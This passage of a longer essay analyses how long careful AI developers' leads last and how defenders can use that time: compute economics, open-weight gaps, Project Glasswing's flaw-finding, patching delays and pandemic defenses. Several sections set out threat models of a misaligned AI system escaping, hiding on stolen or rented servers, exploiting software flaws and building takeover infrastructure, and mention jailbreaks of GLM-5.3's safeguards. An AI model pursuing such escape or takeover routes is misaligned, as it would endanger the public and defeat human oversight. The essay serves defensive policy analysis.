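The four companies also won't know how long their lead is. If it is equally likely to be anything from two to ten months, the average is six, but a six-month defensive program has only a 50% chance of finishing in time. To have a 90% chance, they would have to finish in under three months. This is a good reason to start early, though an early start helps only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

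### Why the biggest spender usually gets there first

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use such falling costs to explain how a developer can stay ahead while everyone else catches up with what it used to have. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing for training, its system's performance is

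*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)),

where *h* converts dollars into calculations and *a* converts calculations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve over time. A given level of performance therefore takes less money, which lets more developers reach it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*, and it keeps the biggest spenders in front. The biggest spenders usually encounter each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, and smaller developers follow.

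A company that outspends its rivals can reach a given capability sooner. If the cost of that capability falls tenfold each year, a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader reaches it a year later. If the cost falls a hundredfold each year, the same company is only six months behind. The leader therefore gains less time from outspending its rivals when training costs fall faster.

This is encouraging if the biggest spenders are also the most careful, but nothing in the model implies that they are. The leader also has to notice when its system has a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that, without rigorous testing, such a capability may become apparent only after many people have access to it. By then the leader may have wasted much of its lead. The lead can also end overnight if someone steals the AI system's weights or the leader decides to publish them.

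Some dangerous systems may not require much money to build. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3, and similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. Having a better model may not give careful developers much protection in such areas, because finding a cure can be harder than designing the weapon.

Leaders can also run out of useful improvements. If a task has a performance ceiling, such as a test on which the best systems already score 99%, more computing power barely improves the leaders' results, and smaller developers catch up. A leader might still defend people by running many more copies of its AI than an attacker can, but only where having more copies helps.

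### Using the time before everyone has it

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she says she wants governments and companies to use that period to make society more resilient.

Toner distinguishes rules about the most advanced AI from rules about a fixed level of ability. The most advanced systems need huge computing clusters, which governments can hope to track. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid remains dangerous after it becomes cheap, and an ability that first requires a world-class cluster may run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch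 anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little. She thinks trying to restrict such an ability forever would fail, and would take away a lot of people's freedom along the way.

Toner does support keeping the newest models private temporarily, for months or years, because this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start before the capability arrives. In the timing condition, this is the same as starting with weaker systems. Many of the measures she has in mind, such as stockpiling masks or planning how to restart the economy after a large cyberattack, don't need AI.

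Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long a buffer might last. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, so in April 2026 the company offered it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after the announcement, the same Anthropic researchers were analyzing GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

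Limiting access probably saved time, because Anthropic didn't have to make the model safe for the general public before defenders could use it. A company could likewise limit a system it only partly trusts to a narrow job and a few users. But finding 10,000 flaws is only the *D* in the timing condition, and the *P* still depends on the owners of the software.

Toner says her argument covers people misusing AI, and that she is much less confident about AI that is smarter than people and acts for itself. A criminal who downloads a model has roughly the abilities the defenders prepared for, but a misaligned system like the fifth company's might improve itself. Defenses that were good enough when it arrived may be inadequate three months later. A buffer could still help people survive the first attack, which such a system may make before it is ready.

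### How far apart developers are now

The leading models are weeks apart. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the top model changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company sometimes replaces its own model at the top, so a company's lead can last longer than a single model's.

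If a developer is seven weeks ahead and spends three extra months on alignment, it finishes about six weeks after its rival. So among the top few companies, even a moderate delay for alignment work could put the leader behind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Researchers measure the gap by finding the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on December 3 with an index of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made a similar comparison for an earlier Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry,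 2026) measured it with an index.

| Model or group | Ability | Time behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model in December 2026 | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the top American open-weight model | General | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
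| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Most of these gaps are between three and seven months. In the worked example, a lead that long would not be enough.

The hacking gap may be shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its tests slightly underrate these models, because its testers made no special effort to bring out their best performance. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. It puts the gap at about 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.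 That projection is uncertain because both trends are short, but a careful developer still shouldn't count on the present gap lasting.

All these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers can try. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' true lead could be longer. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular tests, which might make a follower look closer than it is.

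The careless developer also needn't be one of the followers in the table. Meta got a D+ from the Future of Life Institute's panel, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached only two months earlier. xAI got an F in 2026, but its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores this close are within the index's margin of error, but a developer with poor safety grades can evidently keep up with the leaders, at least for a while.

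Computing power is less evenly spread than scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If training costs fell tenfold a year, a sevenfold advantage would give a lead of about ten months. The measured average of seven months is shorter, perhaps because followers can learn from the leaders' published work and products. Neither country puts all its chips into one training run, so this comparison is very rough.

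Faster growth in the leader's spending could widen the gap again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If a leader's spending quadruples every year and a follower's only doubles, the ratio of their spending doubles every year. With the same tenfold fall in costs, this would add three to four months to the lead each year.

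Prices also matter after the follower catches up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of using a model of a given quality falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year, and another that puts the factor at about 3 to 25 on two sets of math problems. At the low end of the first range, a rival that arrives six months late can run its system for about a third of what the leader paid at the start, so it gets about three times as many copies for the same money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro wasn't as good at it.

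In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. So careful developers with a lead over one careless company may, within a year or so, have to deal with very many people who have the same capability.

### When AI speeds up the research

Months become a misleading unit if AI does much of the work of building better AI. At ten times the present pace, three months would bring thirty months of progress. Two companies three months apart could then have systems as different as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released thirty months later. GPT-4o's November 2024 version scores 129 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.2 scores 174. That difference is more than five times the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026.

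There is no clear sign of a tenfold speedup yet. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but they treat the score as only one data point. They also note that AI could speed up progress by contributing to AI research.

A speedup could make the timing condition harder to meet, even though it speeds up the defenders' research too. Suppose everyone's research goes ten times faster. The fifth company then closes its six-month gap in 18 days. The leaders spend nine days on alignment and three developing defenses, but factories and hospital managers still need six months to install them. The defenders are then almost six months late, instead of four. They would have to cut installation to about four months to be no worse off than before.

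If only the leaders have such AI, they do much better. The fifth company still needs six months, during which the leaders do five years' worth of research. Installation would still finish 12 days late in this example if nobody made it faster. The leaders would probably use some of that research to find defenses that are quicker to install, but the example doesn't account for this.

Carlsmith describes the speedup as a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can trust to improve alignment research, forecasts and defenses, which lets them use the next, more capable AI safely. He wants the second loop to keep up with the first, or people to slow the first down. He thinks that if AI accelerated capabilities research but alignment research still depended on humans, developers would quickly end up with systems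 they couldn't control, unless they held back a great deal.

The best time for the second loop is his "sweet spot", before the AI can disempower people. If that period covers a year of ordinary progress, developers working ten times faster pass through it in about five weeks. A careful developer could stop there and have its AI work on defense, but only until its rivals caught up, which takes 18 days in the example. It would then have to persuade them to stop as well or move on itself.

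The sweet spot would also be an uncomfortable place to stop because, as Carlsmith notes, AIs at that level could drive very fast progress if someone used them for that. He thinks different jobs may have different sweet spots. For instance, AI might be good enough to help countries negotiate before it is good enough to do alignment research, which would be a reason to begin some of the defensive work well before the rest.

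Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI won't be both safe and useful for this work until people have made radical progress on alignment. If they are right, *A* is many years, far longer than any lead in the table. Carlsmith is more optimistic about using AI for alignment research. Who is right matters far more to the timing condition than whether the leading developers are three months ahead or seven.

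### If the careful developers are behind

The careful developers might have no lead, because the fifth company could spend more, skip the alignment work, or make a discovery first. In July 2025, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed about whether defenders could win without a lead.

Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their defenses. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI. He thought the race made this unlikely, because he expected alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

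A six-month delay seemed fine to Davidson because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. He also argued that people should be happier about a world where only one company solves alignment, and saw this as a reason not to merge every project into one.

His point adds a term to the timing condition. Let *B* be the time a misaligned system needs, after it arrives, before it can cause a catastrophe. The defenders then have *L* + *B* months. If they are six months behind, *L* is −6, and with the earlier figures for alignment, development and installation they need

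*B* > 6 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 16 months.

The careful developers finish 20 months early if a takeover needs three years of construction, but 13 months late if it needs three months. So the disagreement is partly about whether a misaligned system has to build anything. It would need factories for a robot army, but might need none for a cyberattack and perhaps only a contract laboratory for a pathogen.

Who builds the factories also matters. If the fifth company's system is hiding on stolen servers, it can't easily build them without somebody asking who owns them, and Davidson's argument looks strong. But Kokotajlo was thinking of an AI that its developer and the government trust, and they would build the factories for it. He also imagined the leading companies using the time to buy up, partner with or crush their competitors, so nobody would be left to catch up. In his view, France would have to defeat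 an army of robots and drones made in the United States and China, so having a power grid that a superintelligence couldn't hack wouldn't be enough.

Kokotajlo's three-month figure also looks less reassuring at the accelerated pace, when three months could bring thirty months of progress and a six-month gap would bring five years. Davidson's argument holds only if construction stays slow while research speeds up, but the defenders' own construction would be just as slow. The defenders would therefore do best with defenses that need little construction or are already in place.

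Even without catching up, a careful company might be able to develop a test for whether an AI is aligned. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, suggested that learning to test for alignment might matter more than being able to build an aligned AI. The careful company could use a good test to persuade the fifth company's managers, or the government, to stop trusting the leading system before that system had the factories. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably keep people from discovering such a test, but that a system only somewhat smarter than people might find this much harder.

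## Finding and fixing software flaws before an attacker uses them

Software fixes are among the easiest defenses to put in place early, because copying them takes little effort. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker who knew about it could have run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, but any device with the old version stays exposed until somebody updates it.

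### From a flaw to an installed fix

| Stage | What happens | What AI can do | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody notices that a program has a flaw | Search huge amounts of code cheaply | Access to capable models |
| Confirmation | An expert reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is | Filter out false alarms | The number of experts |
| Disclosure | The finder privately tells the program's maintainers | Draft the report | Maintainers' time to read it |
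| Patch | The maintainers write, test and release a fix | Suggest a fix | Review and testing, often by volunteers |
| Installation | The owners of computers install the fix | Find outdated machines, test the update | Busy owners, and equipment that no longer gets updates |

AI has sped up discovery the most. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Confirmation is slower because a model can be wrong about whether a flaw is real or how much it matters. Anthropic relies on six outside security firms to check what its models find in open-source programs (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2 the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

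By convention, the finder then waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Installing a patch can take much longer. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that flaws attackers are already using typically take three months to patch. SANS, a security training organization, describes a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access equipment that criminals were using by September 2024. That December, at least 48,933 devices were still exposed and unpatched.

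If discovery takes 30 days, confirmation and disclosure 10, patching 14 and installation 90, a flaw stays open for 144 days after somebody starts looking for it. An AI that cuts discovery to one day only shortens this to 115 days. An attacker gains more from the same AI, because the attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to use it, without waiting for maintainers or hospital managers.

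### When both sides search harder

In their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that equal increases in investment by attackers and defenders can favor attackers at first and defenders later. They used the search for software flaws as one of their examples.

A simple version of the argument has a program with 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed. On average there are

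100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

of these. When both sides search a little, most of what the attacker finds is new to the defender, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. The number peaks at 25, when each side finds half the flaws. After that it falls, because the defender has found nearly everything.

But the defender doesn't fix everything it finds. If it fixes a fraction *f* of those flaws before the attacker attacks, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*) flaws.

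| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 90% | Defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

In this model, if a defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. The part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that favors the defender therefore depends on the slow final stages of finding and fixing flaws, which better flaw-finding AI doesn't speed up by itself.

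The two sides' searches probably wouldn't be independent either. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender that fixes them promptly much more than one that doesn't. There is some evidence of overlap. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), about 1,650 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates, and the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to get to it first. The other finders were usually defenders, but an attacker could find the same flaws.

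### Searching before release

The model also has a fixed number of flaws, whereas programmers add new ones all the time. Buterin sees this as an opportunity, because developers can search a program for flaws before anyone else has it. If everyone can use the best flaw-finding AI, he expects developers to run it on each new version and release only what passes, so attackers would never see the flawed code. He accepts that if only attackers had such an AI, they would find plenty of flaws for a while. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many of the company's partners already use Mythos Preview to check code before release.

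Buterin still expects some flaws to survive. People's intentions are complicated, so a program can do exactly what its developer wrote down and still not do what the developer wanted. Companies may also spend the savings from better tools on more features for unimportant software rather than on security. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive, but the first seems to apply to hospitals, which have complicated rules about who may see or change what. An intruder who logs in with a nurse's password may not break any rule that the software can check. Searching for flaws before release also doesn't protect programs already running on old equipment.

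The most thorough kind of search is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that code meets a specification. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. But it shows only that the code meets the specification, which may leave out a necessary requirement. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

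Verified software has done well in practice. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer, and found errors in every one. But in about six years of computing time they found no wrong translations in the verified part of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. The proofs were sound, but each relied on false assumptions about the specification, the surrounding software or the tools. A proof about software also can't rule out a faulty processor unless someone has verified the processor too.

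Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. For seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, the proof took about 11 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the code. AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, so the work required should fall sharply. People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want and replace the old programs with verified ones. Formal verification therefore looks most useful for small components that many other programs depend on, such as encryption libraries and the software that isolates one data-center customer from another.

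### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, is the main public test of whether early access helps. By May 22, its initial group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, all of high or critical severity. Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, though it thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need such tools.

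Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Anthropic surveyed only some partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it, and these totals don't show how many were fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies like Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products quietly.

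In the open-source part, fixes are far behind discoveries. In its May update, Anthropic counted 1,094 flaws that reviewers had confirmed as serious. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The table covers flaws of every severity. Its May counts of reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

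| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if no more arrived. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were only weeks old and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, 12% is far below the half that defenders need in the simple model, and it doesn't account for the time people take to install the fixes.

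Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought there was "something fishy about the data", since maintainers had patched almost nothing and Anthropic was withholding the details. One reader replied that, without the same missing data, Schneier couldn't rule out that Mythos was better. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of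 unpatched flaws. It instead publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that people can later check that it hasn't changed its account. This partly answers Schneier, but nothing comparable exists for the partners' 129,000 flaws.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, is harsher and counts only the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's total of 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never answered its report, and notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, since it sells data about software flaws. The larger number is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

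Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is more convincing. Since Anthropic couldn't review everything, it has sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, often at their request, without the usual outside check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Checking false alarms leaves maintainers less time for real flaws. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the money will come as credits for using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The credits will help maintainers only if better AI reports and patches reduce the work they have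 to do themselves.

The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 had similar abilities by about September.

Other programs have made more progress with patches, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's Daybreak gives defenders a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for similar work. The Hacker News (2026) compares it with Anthropic's program for vetted security professionals. Google announced an AI agent called CodeMender in October 2025 and said it had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, with people reviewing each one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18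 real flaws. The contest shows that AI can do much of the patching, though fixing planted flaws in a contest doesn't involve dealing with overworked maintainers or anxious customers.

### The PHP flaws

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 security researchers found bugs in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. The bugs stayed unfixed because the researchers thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif showed, with some help from AI, that attackers could use them to take over web servers. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and patches came out on October 21.

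Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that someone had already tried to use the flaws on October 17, and widespread attempts began soon after the patches came out. Many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fixed version, and how to tell whether it had arrived. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

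The feared wave of break-ins didn't come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reflects the general picture in late October. By then, the security analyst Sanabria had seen successful attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) has a headline about an exploit that "ravages servers", but the other accounts don't support that claim.

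The patches came after the first attempted attack but early enough to prevent most of the harm. Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky, because the flaws were very hard to exploit, the published attack programs didn't seem to work, and the two firms with working versions kept them private. He also noted that PHP runs in many forgotten devices, such as twelve-year-old home routers, but he considered these a low risk if nobody could reach them from the internet.

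The mistake of 2024 may matter more than the race in October, because whether a flaw is harmless depends on how capable the attacker is, and attackers' tools improved in those two years. Maintainers sensibly put off fixing flaws that look minor, as Stenberg does with many of his, but a more capable attacker may be able to do serious damage with some of them. A defender preparing for a misaligned system would therefore have to fix many flaws that today's criminals can't use.

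### When patching in a hurry goes wrong

A fix can also break the system it was meant to protect. In November 2026 a week of outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no sign of a cyberattack or a common cause. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on its hurry to patch flaws that AI had found. Because this was only one of several outages, the week is fairly weak evidence about how much harm patching does.

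A clearer example came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. The company had distributed it quickly to almost everyone for the same reason that people rush out patches, though the update wasn't a patch for a flaw. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws.

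How long to test an update before installing it depends on how fast attackers are. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of taking a hospital's network down for a day, an expected loss of 0.02 days. Two weeks of testing would remove that risk, but during those weeks there would be a 0.1% chance of a break-in that takes the network down for ten days, an expected loss of 0.01 days. The hospital should test first. If AI raises the chance of a break-in to 1%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.1 days, and the hospital should install the update at once and accept the occasional outage. If it can wait a few hours, installing the update on a few computers first is a sensible compromise. But if every hospital installs the same faulty update on the same day, they may cause some of the disruption they were trying to prevent.

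### A misaligned system as the attacker

In nearly all this evidence, the attackers are people. The findings about defenders should still apply to a misaligned system, because a hospital that takes three months to install a fix will take three months whoever is attacking. The findings about attackers are a much poorer guide to what a misaligned system would do. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. It could also mean that fixes came in time, or that criminals didn't need new flaws because old ones and stolen passwords were enough. A system that could exploit flaws with little effort might use far more of them.

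Two firms had working exploits for the PHP flaws and kept them private, but that luck probably wouldn't last either. In the invented case, the fifth company's system is about as capable as the best defensive AI, so it might develop its own exploit before most owners had heard of the problem. If it were much more capable than the defenders' systems, it might find flaws that none of them could, and fixing every known flaw wouldn't stop it. Formal verification is more promising against such an attacker because a proof, as long as its assumptions hold, rules out a whole class of errors, including ones nobody has worked out how to exploit.

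Unlike most criminals, a misaligned system needs computers that can run a leading AI model, so it couldn't use a twelve-year-old router. Most suitable computers are in data centers, where professional staff can install fixes quickly. But if there were a million suitable servers and their owners patched 98% of them, 20,000 would still be vulnerable, and the system might need only a few hundred. Patching is therefore better at protecting particular targets, such as the controls of a power grid, than at keeping the system from finding computers to run on. The system could also rent servers with money it had earned or stolen. Patching wouldn't prevent that, so the data center's owner would have to notice that the customer was a misaligned AI.

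## Preparing for engineered pandemics

Defenders can easily copy software fixes, but in biology the attacker has that advantage. A virus copies itself and travels with the people it infects, whereas someone has to manufacture every mask and vaccine dose, deliver it, and persuade a person to use it. This is the main reason people often judge biology the hardest domain to defend.

Defenders can end an outbreak without stopping every infection. The *reproduction number* of a disease is the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 2, 10 cases lead to 20 new ones, then 40, then 80. If it is 0.5, 10 cases lead to 5 new ones, then 2 or 3, and the outbreak dies out. So imperfect defenses are enough if together they keep the reproduction number below 1.

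The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, sorts defenses against pandemics into three groups. Some delay an attack by keeping knowledge and materials from people who might misuse them, some detect an outbreak early, and some prevent infections. He was writing about human attackers, and he thought most of those who want mass death couldn't do original research. They would have to rely on what scientists publish, so he wants governments to stop funding work that identifies viruses able to cause new pandemics. A misaligned system that was good at science would depend less on published work, so withholding knowledge would delay it less.

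### Bringing the reproduction number below one

Buterin thinks a combination of defenses could cut the spread of airborne diseases perhaps 10- to 20-fold. Cleaner air might reduce transmission 4-fold. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected, so that they can stay home, might reduce it another 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune defenses of the nose and lungs another 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total is

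4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A reproduction number of 15, about that of measles, would fall to 15 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.83. An outbreak that started with 100 cases would then die out after about 600 cases in total.

Now suppose the three effects are only 2-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.25-fold. Together they reduce transmission 3.75-fold, which leaves a reproduction number of 4. The same 100 cases lead to 400 new ones, then 1,600, and more than 100,000 in the fifth round.

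The effects could easily shrink that much, even if every device works as well as Buterin hopes, because some people won't have it or won't use it. If cleaner air covers two-thirds of the places where people infect one another, a quarter of the transmission remains in those places and all of it remains elsewhere:

2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2.

The 4-fold effect has become a 2-fold one. Even perfect filters in two-thirds of those places would give only a 3-fold reduction.

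| Defense | Effect at full coverage | Actual coverage | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4-fold | Two-thirds of the places where people infect one another | 2-fold |
| Instant testing | 3-fold | Half of infected people | 1.5-fold |
| Stronger immunity | 1.5-fold | 60% of people | 1.25-fold |
| All three | 18-fold | | 3.75-fold |

The estimate also depends on how contagious the disease would be without defenses, which is unknown for a disease that doesn't exist yet. If the reproduction number were above 18, the outbreak would grow even with the full effects. If it were 3, roughly that of the original Covid-19 virus, even the weaker set of defenses would cut it to 0.8 and stop the outbreak. Buterin says his methods would be enough to stop measles, but that is true only toward the upper end of his range, since a 10-fold reduction would leave measles with a reproduction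 number of 1.5.

The effects also might not quite multiply, because people who stay home after a positive test can still infect their families, and homes may be the last buildings to get good filters. Buterin offers the figures as a rough guess and thinks much better figures are possible in theory. A partial defense against pandemics would also be enough for his argument about deterrence.

### Screening orders for DNA

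Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2022 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, were already doing this at considerable expense, but other suppliers presumably weren't. Esvelt estimated that secure screening of every order could reduce unauthorized access more than 100-fold. He has a stake in the idea because he co-founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which develops a screening system.

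A public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. Esvelt proposes that scientists report a new danger privately to the people who run the screening system, who would add it to the list along with many plausible decoys. Suppliers could then block orders for it without anyone announcing that it exists.

AI might help screeners judge unfamiliar sequences, but it can't make suppliers screen their orders. Esvelt wants laws that require screening for every DNA order, and later for the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. Most countries would need such laws, since a customer refused in one could otherwise order from another. Screening wouldn't stop an attacker with enough resources to do without commercial suppliers. The fifth company's system has no laboratory when it escapes, so screening could be a real obstacle early on and a much smaller one later.

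### Noticing an outbreak early

Most tests look for a known disease. In untargeted sequencing, a laboratory reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as airport wastewater, and a computer looks for fragments that are becoming exponentially more common. Every pandemic grows exponentially at some stage, so Esvelt expects this method to catch even diseases like HIV, which people can carry for years before they feel ill. For the same reason, Buterin doubts that the silent infections in *AI 2027* could reach the whole world without setting off alarms.

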